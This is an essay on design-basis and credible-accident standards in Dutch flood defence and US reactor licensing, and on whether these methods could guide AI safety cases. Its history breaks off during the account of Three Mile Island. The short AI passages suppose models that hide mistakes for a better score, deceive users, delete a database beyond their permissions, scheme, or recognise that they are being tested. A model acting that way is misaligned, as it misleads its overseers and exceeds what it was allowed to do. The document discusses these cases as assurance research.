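# Design-basis threats and credible-accident standards, and whether they could be used to assure AI alignment

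## What it means to design against a bounded set of dangers

A design basis is the written set of events or attackers that engineers must show a system can withstand. Nuclear regulators began to work this way in the 1950s, and the people who certify aircraft and guard nuclear material use similar methods. They all design for more than ordinary conditions but less than everything imaginable. They write down the dangers the design must withstand and make separate provision for the rest. Some safety engineers now ask whether AI developers could define such a set too, and use it to judge whether an AI system is safe enough to release.

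### Three heights for a sea wall

A sea wall is the simplest example of the choice, and the Dutch left unusually full records of how they made it. On 1 February 1953 the normal tide at Hoek van Holland, on the North Sea coast near Rotterdam, would have reached 0.81 m above the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. A storm added another 3.04 m, raising the sea to 3.85 m. Dikes broke in 67 places across the south-west, and 1,836 people died in the Netherlands (Voorendt, 2015, *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy*). In the simplified example used here, a builder now wants a wall at Hoek van Holland. The example ignores waves, so the wall's height is the height of still water that it holds back.

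An average-case standard requires a system to behave well under the conditions it usually meets. A sea wall meets this standard if it keeps out the usual tide. The engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder examined 35,287 high waters recorded between 1888 and 1937. About half were above the mean of 0.88 m, so a wall of exactly that height would have let the sea in some 350 times a year. A wall a metre or so high would keep the sea out on most days, but it would be useless in a storm like that of 1953.

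The Delta Committee, which the Dutch government appointed less than three weeks after the flood, chose 5.00 m. It estimated that the sea had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding that level in any given year, or roughly 1% over a century. It put the chance of a surge like that of 1953 at about 1 in 250 per year, so a wall just tall enough for 1953 would have about a one in three chance of facing a higher flood within a century. The 5.00 m level is a design basis, meaning a rare, severe, specified event that the wall must survive, with no guarantee that it would survive anything worse.

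A wall could not be designed for the largest flood that physics allows, because nobody could name a level that the sea cannot exceed. The committee did ask how much higher the 1953 flood could have been. A higher astronomical tide would have added 0.44 m, a less fortunate storm track 0.30 m, a closer coincidence of peak wind and high tide 0.21 m, and resonance in the sea basin 0.20 m. Together these would have added 1.15 m to the 3.85 m reached in 1953, for a total of 5.00 m. That total is not a physical maximum, because each factor could have been worse still, and studies by the Dutch meteorological institute showed that considerably higher surges are possible. An earlier Dutch committee had planned for 3.40 m because it took the highest wind effect in thirty years of measurements to be the highest possible, and the 1953 flood rose 45 cm above that level.

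A worst-case standard requires a system to stay safe under every condition not ruled out. At Hoek van Holland, this gives the builder no specific flood level to build for. One can sometimes meet such a standard by removing the danger altogether, for instance by moving everyone to high ground. Otherwise the builder picks a large figure and calls it the maximum, and that figure then serves as a design basis.

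### The four parts of a design basis

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary defines a design basis as "the range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account in the design". Designers select these by established criteria, and the facility must withstand all of them without exceeding its authorised limits. The definition therefore includes a list, a rule for choosing what goes on it, and limits the facility must meet. A design basis also needs a way to check that the facility meets them.

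The wall's list has one entry, a water level. A reactor's list is long: broken pipes, stopped pumps, control rods thrown out of the core, operators' mistakes, and equipment failures that follow a fire or an earthquake. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Design-basis accident*, defines a design-basis accident as a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems needed for public health and safety. In its guide to the safety analysis of nuclear power plants, the IAEA asks analysts to compile the list systematically, using structured hazard studies, the lists of similar plants and operating experience, and to review it throughout the plant's life. Identifying, categorising and grouping such events takes up all of GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 15.2* (2025), part of a submission to British regulators. Where the danger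 is deliberate, the list instead describes the attackers' number, skills, tools and inside help.

The dangers on the list are usually called "credible", meaning likely enough to include, by a stated rule or by expert judgement. The Dutch rule was a frequency. The committee considered a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a flood reasonable, which comes to about 1 in 10,000 per year. The mathematician David van Dantzig weighed the cost of dikes against the losses from flooding and reached a much stricter standard, a 1 in 125,000 yearly chance of disaster and a level of 6.00 m. He told the committee it would one day regret its low standard. The committee answered that water above the design level would not immediately destroy everything behind the dike, and that society should weigh floods against its other risks.

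Even the link between 5.00 m and 1 in 10,000 had to be negotiated. The tide records ran only from 1888 to 1956, so estimating a 10,000-year flood meant extending a curve far beyond the data. Van Dantzig's institute first put the 10,000-year level at 5.13 m, then higher, and finally called 5.00 m "not entirely unacceptable". Voorendt reports that a 2014 reanalysis, with 150 years of data, gave 4.84 m, so the committee's figure has held up fairly well. But it was a judgement informed by statistics, and experts who agreed on the data still disagreed about the standard.

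The next element is the acceptance criterion, the measurable limit that must still hold when the event happens. For the dike, the criterion is that it must not breach. For a reactor, the criteria concern how much radioactive material escapes or the condition of the barriers that contain it, so a plant can suffer expensive damage and still pass.

The last part is a check in which analysts assume that the event has happened, however unlikely, and calculate whether the criterion holds under pessimistic assumptions. Early reactor analysts made every assumption pessimistic, including those about the physics. The IAEA now discourages this because exaggerated assumptions can hide important phenomena or cancel each other out. Analysts now commonly pair realistic computer models with unfavourable starting conditions and conservative assumptions about which safety systems will work. The fully pessimistic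 approach still has a role where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited.

The Delta Committee specified a water level partly because too little was known about how dikes fail to calculate the probability of failure, which the committee would have liked to know. A design event let the engineers build without that probability, though they still needed to know how often the sea reaches a given height.

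### One event standing in for many

A pipe can break at any place, by any amount and at any moment, so engineers can't list every case. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, explains that engineers usually choose justified worst cases that bound the infinite possibilities, such as the largest object that might strike a reactor building, and design for those. Each worst case covers many milder ones, so a wall that holds back 5 m of water doesn't need to be tested at 4 m. In the IAEA's example, one feedwater pump stops, all of them stop, or the feedwater line breaks. All three events reduce the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor, so analysts group them under "loss of main feedwater" and use one sequence to represent them.

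The inference works only if the members of a family differ in degree and threaten the system in the same way. It can fail for dikes and other earth embankments. In 1918 a passenger train derailed near the Dutch town of Weesp when 95 m of railway embankment, already in poor condition and soaked by long rain, liquefied. An earthen sea dike can also give way from within while the water is well below its crest, and a calculation based on overflow alone will miss this. Dutch practice has since changed, and according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*, new standards took effect in 2017, with stricter protection where a flood would do more harm. Reliability standards like those studied in *Risk-Aware Updating of Reliability Standards for Flood Defences* (den Heijer, van Gelder and Kok, 2025) set a probability that a stretch of dike fails, which can account for causes other than height.

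The best-known failure of this inference was in nuclear power. Regulators and industry had asked what the worst equipment failure could be, and had carefully studied the break of a huge cooling pipe, known as the large loss-of-coolant accident. *Attitudes and Practices*, a chapter from the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, describes the resulting attitude that if large breaks could be controlled, there was no need to worry as much about lesser accidents. But a large break develops so quickly that machinery has to respond on its own, while a small one may develop slowly enough that the outcome depends on what the operators do. The equipment failures at Three Mile Island were much less dramatic than those the analysts had studied most thoroughly, yet part of the core melted. Pigford, one of the commissioners, added in *Supplemental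 View* that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident before it happened, but had given it too little emphasis in their planning.

Partly for such reasons, the IAEA asks for several bounding cases, which together must pose the greatest challenge to each acceptance criterion. Because the worst case for one criterion may not be the worst for another, analysts examine the same loss of coolant separately for its effects on core cooling, containment pressure, and the release of radioactive material.

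Some events will fall outside the list however carefully people compile it. Defence in depth provides for them with several independent layers of protection, arranged so that serious harm follows only if all of them fail. The IAEA distinguishes five levels. Operators first prevent faults, then catch abnormal operation early, then control accidents within the design basis, then limit severe accidents that go beyond it, and finally reduce the harm from any large release. At Fukushima in 2011, only the last two levels remained once the tsunami had come over the sea wall. AI developers have borrowed the term, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes them combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. Independence is the difficult requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume that differently built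 components fail independently, and two AI monitors trained on similar data may well miss the same thing.

### What changes when the system is an AI

An engineer can read the program of a conventional autopilot and work out why it holds its altitude. Engineers can seldom do this with a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the central problem, because assurance of software in critical systems rests largely on understanding how the software works in every circumstance. Without that understanding, assessors fall back on testing from the outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very low confidence. They recommend surrounding the learned component with simpler ones, such as a runtime guard, that engineers can check properly.

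An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. *AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the system through which the model acts: its software, its permissions, and the people overseeing it. A model that hides a mistake to earn a better score is an example of the first. If a model wipes a database that it never needed access to, at least part of the fault lies in the permissions. This distinction lets engineers treat the model as a source of danger and design everything around it to contain what it might do.

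The claim that they have succeeded would normally go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and several AI developers have adopted the idea. Feakins and colleagues think they have adopted too little of it. AI safety cases tend to be written at release and to rest on testers having found nothing dangerous. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly rests mostly on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of it.

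*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also notes that safety engineers ordinarily list hazards before arguing about them. An argument that a model is incapable of scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own) lacked that step until a fuller safety case supplied it. A design basis would provide such a list from the start. Feakins and colleagues might have reservations about it, since they object to hardening safety arguments into rigid standards. The list of dangers can be fixed while the argument about how to meet them stays open, but their objection holds for any list that nobody revises.

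The choice among the three standards matters for alignment. Suppose a training method is meant to stop a model from deceiving its users. Testers put 100,000 ordinary requests to the trained model and find no deception, so the method passes an average-case test. Then a researcher finds one peculiar sequence of instructions under which the model does deceive, so the method fails a worst-case test. Neither result settles whether the method is good enough. With zero failures in 100,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence, or 300 deceptions a day at ten million daily requests. Even that estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. The peculiar instructions might never occur outside the laboratory, or an attacker might soon use them.

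Somebody has to specify which conditions the model must withstand, why those conditions matter, and how much deception is too much. Bloomfield and Rushby found this missing from the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges from 2024, which focus on hostile settings and catastrophic outcomes without explaining how these were chosen. They also want representative, everyday risks considered, since a minor harm may become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale. They propose design-basis events as one tool, but doubt that a list of such events for AI could easily cover enough.

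The Delta Committee had nearly seventy years of tide records to extrapolate from, but nobody has a comparable record of how often AI systems become misaligned or how much harm follows. A misaligned model would be both the system under test and the adversary, and it might recognise that it was being tested.

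## The maximum credible accident in reactor licensing, 1950s to 1967

American reactor regulators began with far less evidence than the Delta Committee had in its tide records. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that the AEC did not yet know how radiation would affect the materials in a reactor, or how water would react with the metals in the core. Companies were also proposing several quite different designs, so experience with one was of limited help in judging another.

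Older industries had learned from their accidents. Many steam boilers exploded during more than a century of use before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code in 1915. Nobody wanted to learn about reactors that way. The physicist Edward Teller chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee, founded in 1947. "The trials had to be on paper because the actual errors could be catastrophic," he recalled in the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*.

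The urgent question was where to build reactors. Utilities wanted them near their customers because long power lines cost money, while people worried about escaping radioactivity wanted them far away. A believable estimate of the chance of disaster would have helped, but in 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory could only put it between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year for each reactor. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means anywhere from one disaster every thousand years to one every ten million. In their worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

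### From distance to containment

Teller's committee relied at first on distance. It imagined a reactor with no building around it, from which half the fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) escaped in a cloud. It then asked how far away a person would have to be to receive no more than 300 roentgens, itself an extremely severe dose. By 1948 the answer had become a rule of thumb:

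exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

A 10-megawatt reactor needed empty land around it to a radius of one mile. The 250-megawatt B reactor at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for weapons, needed a radius of five miles. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reproduces a map on which the circles around the Hanford reactors extend beyond the government's reservation. A large modern power station would have needed a radius of about 17 miles, or some 900 square miles.

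Engineers found a substitute for land in the early 1950s, when General Electric enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Nearly all later American power reactors had such a containment. Someone then had to decide what the shell should be able to hold. Teller's committee asked each designer to describe the worst "plausible mishap" in a report and show that the plant could prevent it or limit the harm. This mishap soon became known as the "maximum credible accident". Regulators eventually defined it as the single equipment failure or operating error that would cause a more hazardous release of fission products than any other credible accident.

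### What counted as incredible

Regulators used the word "credible" to set a standard between two extremes that seemed unrealistic. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have limited reactors to sites hundreds of miles from a town, but they could have allowed one in the middle of a city if they assumed that designers had provided safeguards against everything and that all of them would work.

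For light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and which most American utilities went on to buy, they settled on the complete rupture of a large coolant pipe. Several worse events were left over, and engineers had a different reason for dismissing each:

- A runaway chain reaction had been the main fear with research reactors. According to *The Commercial Demand is Born*, a web history of the period, engineers thought it not really credible in commercial plants, whose controls limited how fast the reaction could speed up.
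- The steel vessel around the core might burst. Engineers put this beyond credibility because industrial pressure vessels had an excellent record and a mature code governed how to build them. No containment of the time could have held the results, so a great deal rested on that judgement.
- A meteor might hit the plant. Bartel gives this as an example of something possible that nobody considered a credible start to an accident.

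The regulators also assumed that the containment itself would stay intact.

None of these judgements was based on a calculated frequency. In 1958 one member of the safety committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), said that his colleagues always assumed a maximum credible accident would happen but had never analysed how likely it was.

They had no fixed acceptance criterion either. For a small plant at Elk River, Minnesota, the applicant assumed that the whole core melted and released all its radioactive iodine into the containment. Someone who stood at the site boundary for eight hours would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid (the rem is a unit of radiation dose that reflects biological harm). The committee and the AEC's staff worried that accepting this figure might imply approval of a far too lenient standard, but they recommended the site, with conditions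 on the containment and the surrounding land. Other applicants chose their own assumptions, and the NRC later observed that they differed widely in how much radioactivity they assumed would escape and what dose they proposed to accept.

### The siting rule of 1962

Clifford Beck, who led the AEC's hazards staff, wanted published criteria. His first attempt, in 1959, specified only distances: at least a quarter of a mile around any reactor, more around a large one, and 10 to 20 miles between a large reactor and a large city. The industry objected that the public would remember the numbers and that nobody could predict what would count as "large" in a few years. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

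Beck's second attempt became the siting rule, 10 CFR Part 100, in 1962. This time the distances came from a calculation. The analyst assumes that the core melts and that all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and similar elements, and 1% of its solids enter the containment. In the AEC's worked example, the containment holds but leaks 0.1% of its contents per day. The analyst then calculates the dose at each distance, assuming that the wind carries the leak towards the public in unfavourable weather.

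Two dose limits then fix the boundaries of two zones. The plant's owner must control the inner zone, called the exclusion area, and nobody may live there without the owner's consent. A person at its edge must receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours. The low population zone surrounds it, and the same limits apply at its outer edge for the entire accident. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people must be at least one and a third times as far from the reactor as that outer edge. Beck's staff added this last distance because an accident worse than the maximum credible one remained possible.

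Containment made an enormous difference to the amount of land required. The table sets Teller's formula beside the 1962 method for three early plants.

| Plant | Thermal power (megawatts) | Exclusion radius by the 1948 formula (miles) | By the 1962 method (miles) | Actual (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden 1, Illinois | 630 | 7.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Indian Point 1, New York | 585 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
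| Elk River, Minnesota | 58 | 2.4 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The last two columns agree closely because Beck's staff had set out to describe existing practice. Indian Point fell short, and the AEC accepted a double containment as compensation. The agreement shows that the AEC had been fairly consistent, but it isn't evidence that the distances were safe, because no accident had tested them.

The numbers were also less firmly established than they looked. Radiation experts broadly accepted 25 rem as a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for workers, but they did not agree on 300 rem to the thyroid, and a scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued for half that. NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* describes how engineers nevertheless went on to use the same assumed release well beyond siting, to design sprays that clean the containment air and to check that operators could stay in the control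 room.

### A large pipe breaks

The siting calculation assumes a melted core, regardless of how the emergency equipment performed. A second analysis of the same pipe break, which grew in importance from 1966, examines whether that equipment can prevent the core from melting. The detailed rules for this second analysis date from the early 1970s, and it remains the classic example of design-basis accident analysis.

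In a pressurised-water reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, the cooling water is at about 300 °C and stays liquid only because it is held at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The analyst supposes that the largest coolant pipe breaks completely and that water pours from both ends. The pressure collapses, the water flashes into steam, and most of it leaves the reactor vessel in less than half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but the fission products in the fuel keep giving off heat as they decay, and the core has lost the coolant that would carry this heat away. Just after shutdown, the decay heat is about 7% of full power, or 210 megawatts.

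The analyst then assumes that the station also loses its outside electricity supply and that the emergency equipment suffers one failure, whichever would do the most damage. For instance, one of two emergency diesel generators might not start, leaving half the pumps without power. The AEC wrote this single-failure assumption into its general design criteria in 1971. If one event disables several components, their loss counts as one failure. Under this assumption, designers must provide at least two of everything essential, but they don't need to know how often diesel generators fail. The assumption does not cover two independent failures at once, however likely they are.

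The inputs are pessimistic too. The rule the AEC adopted at the end of 1973 requires the analysis to assume that the reactor has been running 2% above its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% above the standard values. The analysis must also assume that any emergency water arriving while the reactor is still emptying through a broken inlet pipe is lost.

Now the emergency core cooling system responds. As the pressure falls, tanks of water under compressed gas, called accumulators, empty themselves into the system without needing any pump. Pumps driven by the surviving generator take over and refill the vessel from the bottom. Meanwhile the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel, has been heating up. The water has to reach it in time, and the 1973 rule defines "in time" by five criteria:

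- The cladding must stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of its thickness at any point.
- The hydrogen produced must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted with steam.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

The temperature limit is far below the melting point of zirconium because the hot metal reacts with steam well before it melts. The reaction produces more heat and hydrogen, and it leaves the metal brittle. Brittle tubes may shatter when cold water hits them, and a heap of fragments is much harder to cool than an array of rods. A plant that fails the calculation can still pass by running at lower power.

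All this depends on the calculation correctly predicting where the water goes. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho emptied a small electrically heated model, with a core nine inches long, and injected emergency water. Walker and Wellock report that about 90% of the water went out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not show that real systems would fail. But nobody had predicted it, and the AEC was relying on the same methods to license plants. *The Commercial Demand is Born* records that the ACRS had raised a similar worry about Westinghouse's accumulators in 1966.

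### Larger reactors, 1965 to 1967

Manufacturers scaled up reactors very quickly in the 1960s. By the end of the decade utilities were ordering plants of 800 to 1,100 electrical megawatts, although most operating experience came from units of 200 megawatts or less. The AEC's assumptions about what could happen inside a containment dated from the smaller reactors.

Brookhaven's scientists saw the effect of reactor size when they updated their 1957 study. One of their estimates, which assumed a large hole in the containment among other things, was 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the update. The scientists had assumed the hole was already there, for example because someone had left a door open, but the ACRS was beginning to ask whether an accident could cause one.

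The ACRS looked first at the pressure vessel. In November 1965 it warned the AEC that a massive rupture, though very unlikely, could break the containment. Manufacturers were indignant, and one industry representative asked where this "thinking up things to protect against" would stop. The AEC kept vessel rupture outside the design basis but issued stricter criteria for making and inspecting vessels. By 1968 the ACRS was largely satisfied with how vessels were made and inspected, but it still wanted safeguards in case a vessel did rupture before anyone built large reactors in more populous places.

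A melted core was harder to dismiss, because the siting rule already assumed one. Experts had been confident that a small reactor's containment would hold even if the fuel melted through the vessel. But larger cores produced more decay heat, and Walker and Wellock point out that manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might now go through the vessel and then the concrete floor, a scenario that became known as the "China syndrome". It might also set off a steam explosion or release gases that would explode. The AEC had treated the containment as an independent last barrier, but it now appeared that a core failure could breach the containment too.

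The question became urgent in the summer of 1966, when the ACRS was reviewing a third reactor at Dresden, southwest of Chicago, and a second at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City. Neither manufacturer had a proven way to deal with a molten core. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not rely on it. Both companies instead proposed stronger emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. The ACRS approved both plants on that basis. It also drafted a letter urging the AEC to develop, within about two years, designs that could survive a meltdown even if emergency cooling failed. The AEC's commissioners, worried about the public's reaction, asked the committee to hold the letter back. They also set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge.

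Ergen's task force reported in October 1967 that existing emergency cooling was reliable enough, but it conceded that if the cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that the containment would hold. The AEC's own staff thought the task force too optimistic, because existing tests did not adequately show that emergency cooling would work. The NRC traces the agency's later research on severe accidents partly to this report and to the ACRS's February 1968 reply, which called for vigorous research into core melting.

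Applicants still analysed a pipe break, but public safety now depended mainly on keeping the core from melting. The siting rule, which assumed a melted core inside an intact building, stayed in force, although the AEC could no longer be sure that the building would survive a meltdown in the largest reactors. Requirements aimed directly at meltdowns came only after later accidents.

### Was the line arbitrary?

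Several critics said so at the time. The ACRS itself had opposed putting Beck's numbers into a regulation, because no experiment could confirm them and the public might take them as certain. Industry groups called the population-centre distance arbitrary. Others pointed out that private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and that manufacturers refused to go ahead until the government added $500 million in 1957. John Palfrey, an AEC commissioner, noted in 1965 that if reactors moved into cities, it would look as though the risk was small enough to impose on the public but too large for the companies to bear. In Britain, F. R. Farmer objected in 1967 to dividing accidents into credible and incredible at all.

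Beck granted that his figures were arbitrary, but replied that the AEC had been making the same judgements for years, case by case and without published guidelines. With published figures, an applicant could see what the AEC expected and try to show that a particular plant deserved different figures. Beck thought companies would do more research to "beat the system".

The defenders could also say that nobody had a better method. General Electric had tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster at Hanford in 1953. Within eight months it found that it could not, partly because its staff could not imagine all the ways a reactor might fail, and Bartel reports that it was still saying so in 1964. In 1965, consultants examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation for the AEC and concluded with 95% confidence only that the chance of catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 per reactor per year.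 That is about the limit one would calculate from 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe, and it is far too weak to justify licensing a reactor. Expert estimates ran as low as 1 in a billion.

This seems to me a good defence of drawing a line somewhere.

Beck's staff used cautious figures for weather and dose to cover what they did not know, but those margins were small compared with the effect of the most important assumption, that the containment would hold. A building that leaks 0.1% a day releases about one part in 12,000 of its contents in the first two hours. If it breaks open, nearly all the airborne material could escape, and no plausible allowance for the weather would make up for such a large difference.

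## Probabilities challenge the credible accident, 1967 to 1990

Once a melted core seemed able to break open the containment building, regulators could no longer maintain that even the worst credible accident would do the public little harm. Alvin Weinberg, the longtime director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry then had to admit a severe accident was possible and argue that it was extremely improbable. But nobody had a probability that other experts would accept. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), describes one set of estimates from the mid-1960s that the AEC's staff judged useless. The estimates were so optimistic that they implied a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident.

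### Farmer's curve

F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, thought it arbitrary to regulate by a fixed set of accidents. Under such a rule, designers must protect fully against an accident just likely enough to count as credible but may ignore a slightly less likely one, even if it would do far more harm. In 1967 Farmer proposed analysing "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences" instead.

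His curve sets a permitted frequency for each size of accident. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), explain that Farmer measured size by the release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid. On logarithmic scales the line falls with a slope of −1.5:

permitted frequency ∝ (size of release)^−1.5

A release ten times larger must therefore be about 32 times rarer. If the line allowed a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years, for example, it would allow 10,000 curies only once in about 32,000 years. A slope of −1 would treat one release of 10,000 curies as no worse than ten releases of 1,000. Farmer made his line steeper because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, though later British papers used −1. He also proposed an overall limit of 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year,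 or one per century of a reactor's operation.

With the curve, engineers no longer had to decide whether an accident was credible, but they had to know how often it would happen and add up the risks of different accidents. Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, pointed out that many accidents could each fall below the line and still amount to too much risk. Farmer had assumed that only a few would come near it. In the example above, fifty different ways of releasing 10,000 curies, each just within the limit, would together produce such a release about once in 640 years. An analyst could even bring an unacceptable accident under the line by splitting it into ten variants and plotting each separately, and could do the same under any rule that screens events one at a time.

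### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures that have happened. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme.

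Imagine a reactor that loses its normal supply of feedwater once in ten years. Emergency pump A should then take over, and if it fails, an identical pump B. The fault tree for pump A has two branches: its motor fails to start (probability 0.006) or its valve stays shut (0.004). Either is enough to stop the water, so the analyst adds them and gets about 0.01. Core damage requires both pumps to fail, so here the analyst multiplies:

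0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a mechanic who leaves both valves shut. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, and each pump fails on its own with a probability of 0.009. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.00108.

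| After the feedwater stops | Pumps fail independently | A tenth of failures disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Pump A works | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| A fails, B works | Once in 1,010 years | Once in 1,120 years |
| Both fail, core damaged | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 9,250 years |

Core damage is now about eleven times more frequent, although each pump is as reliable as before. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to one mistake a common-cause failure. If the pumps failed independently, adding a third identical one would make core damage a hundred times rarer, at once in 10 million years. But if the same mechanic shuts its valve too, the frequency stays near once in 10,000 years. The method also needs failure records for the parts, which engineers could collect for pumps and valves.

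A dispute over this point began in 1969. Ordinary disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater, require a reactor to shut itself down about once a year. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand attempts, because an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all its duplicate parts at once. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. By Epler's figures, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average about one failed shutdown a year.

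General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, and all four American manufacturers argued that the event was not credible. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called General Electric's estimate "nonsense". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. It's easy to reach a figure like General Electric's by multiplying the chances of failures assumed to be independent. Five failures, each with a chance of one in a thousand, come to one in a thousand trillion, but the calculation is invalid if a shared defect can cause them together.

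### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk from a whole reactor. Its leaders hoped he would discredit the frightening casualty figures from Brookhaven. Rasmussen warned them that his estimate would be imprecise. In May 1973, before his team had done much work on fault trees, he told the commissioners that the chance of a core melt with serious health consequences was roughly one in a million. That agreed with what most of them already believed about meltdowns, and they told him to go ahead.

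His team's finished estimate was very different. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the NRC expected by 1980, that meant about a 1 in 200 chance each year of a core melt at one of them. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant. Such an assessment lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million, but Bartel notes that the team examined only two reactors in detail.

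Meltdowns were thus much more likely than people at the AEC had assumed, but the team also expected most of them to do little harm outside the plant. It calculated the health effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population. The most likely result was less than one death. The team estimated the probability of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at about 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.

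Wellock lists small leaks, human error and common-cause failures as major contributors to the risk. The important result for design-basis analysis was that the large pipe break, which designers had spent years analysing, contributed much less. A burst reactor vessel was so unlikely that it added nothing noticeable. The analysis of the large break was still useful, because it gave plants powerful emergency cooling.

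The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction, which would put the chance of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year. In 1977 the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were sure that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty, because it had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and could not quantify common-cause failures. Other errors overstated the risk. For example, the study gave operators no credit for improvising, as they did during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

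Rasmussen's team had conceded that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that mattered. Lewis's panel agreed that a complete list was impossible in principle, but weren't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

Defenders of the study disputed the direction of its error more than the size. A report from the research company Science Applications, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the study's risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

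The Lewis panel nevertheless thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. It complained that the agency still gave too little attention, in both research and regulation, to small leaks, human error and the ordinary disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Staff could cautiously use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

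### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying feedwater to the second reactor at Three Mile Island stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. The backup pumps failed to deliver water, which Bartel attributes to an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had shut. Cooling water drained out through the valve. The operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and the core began to melt.

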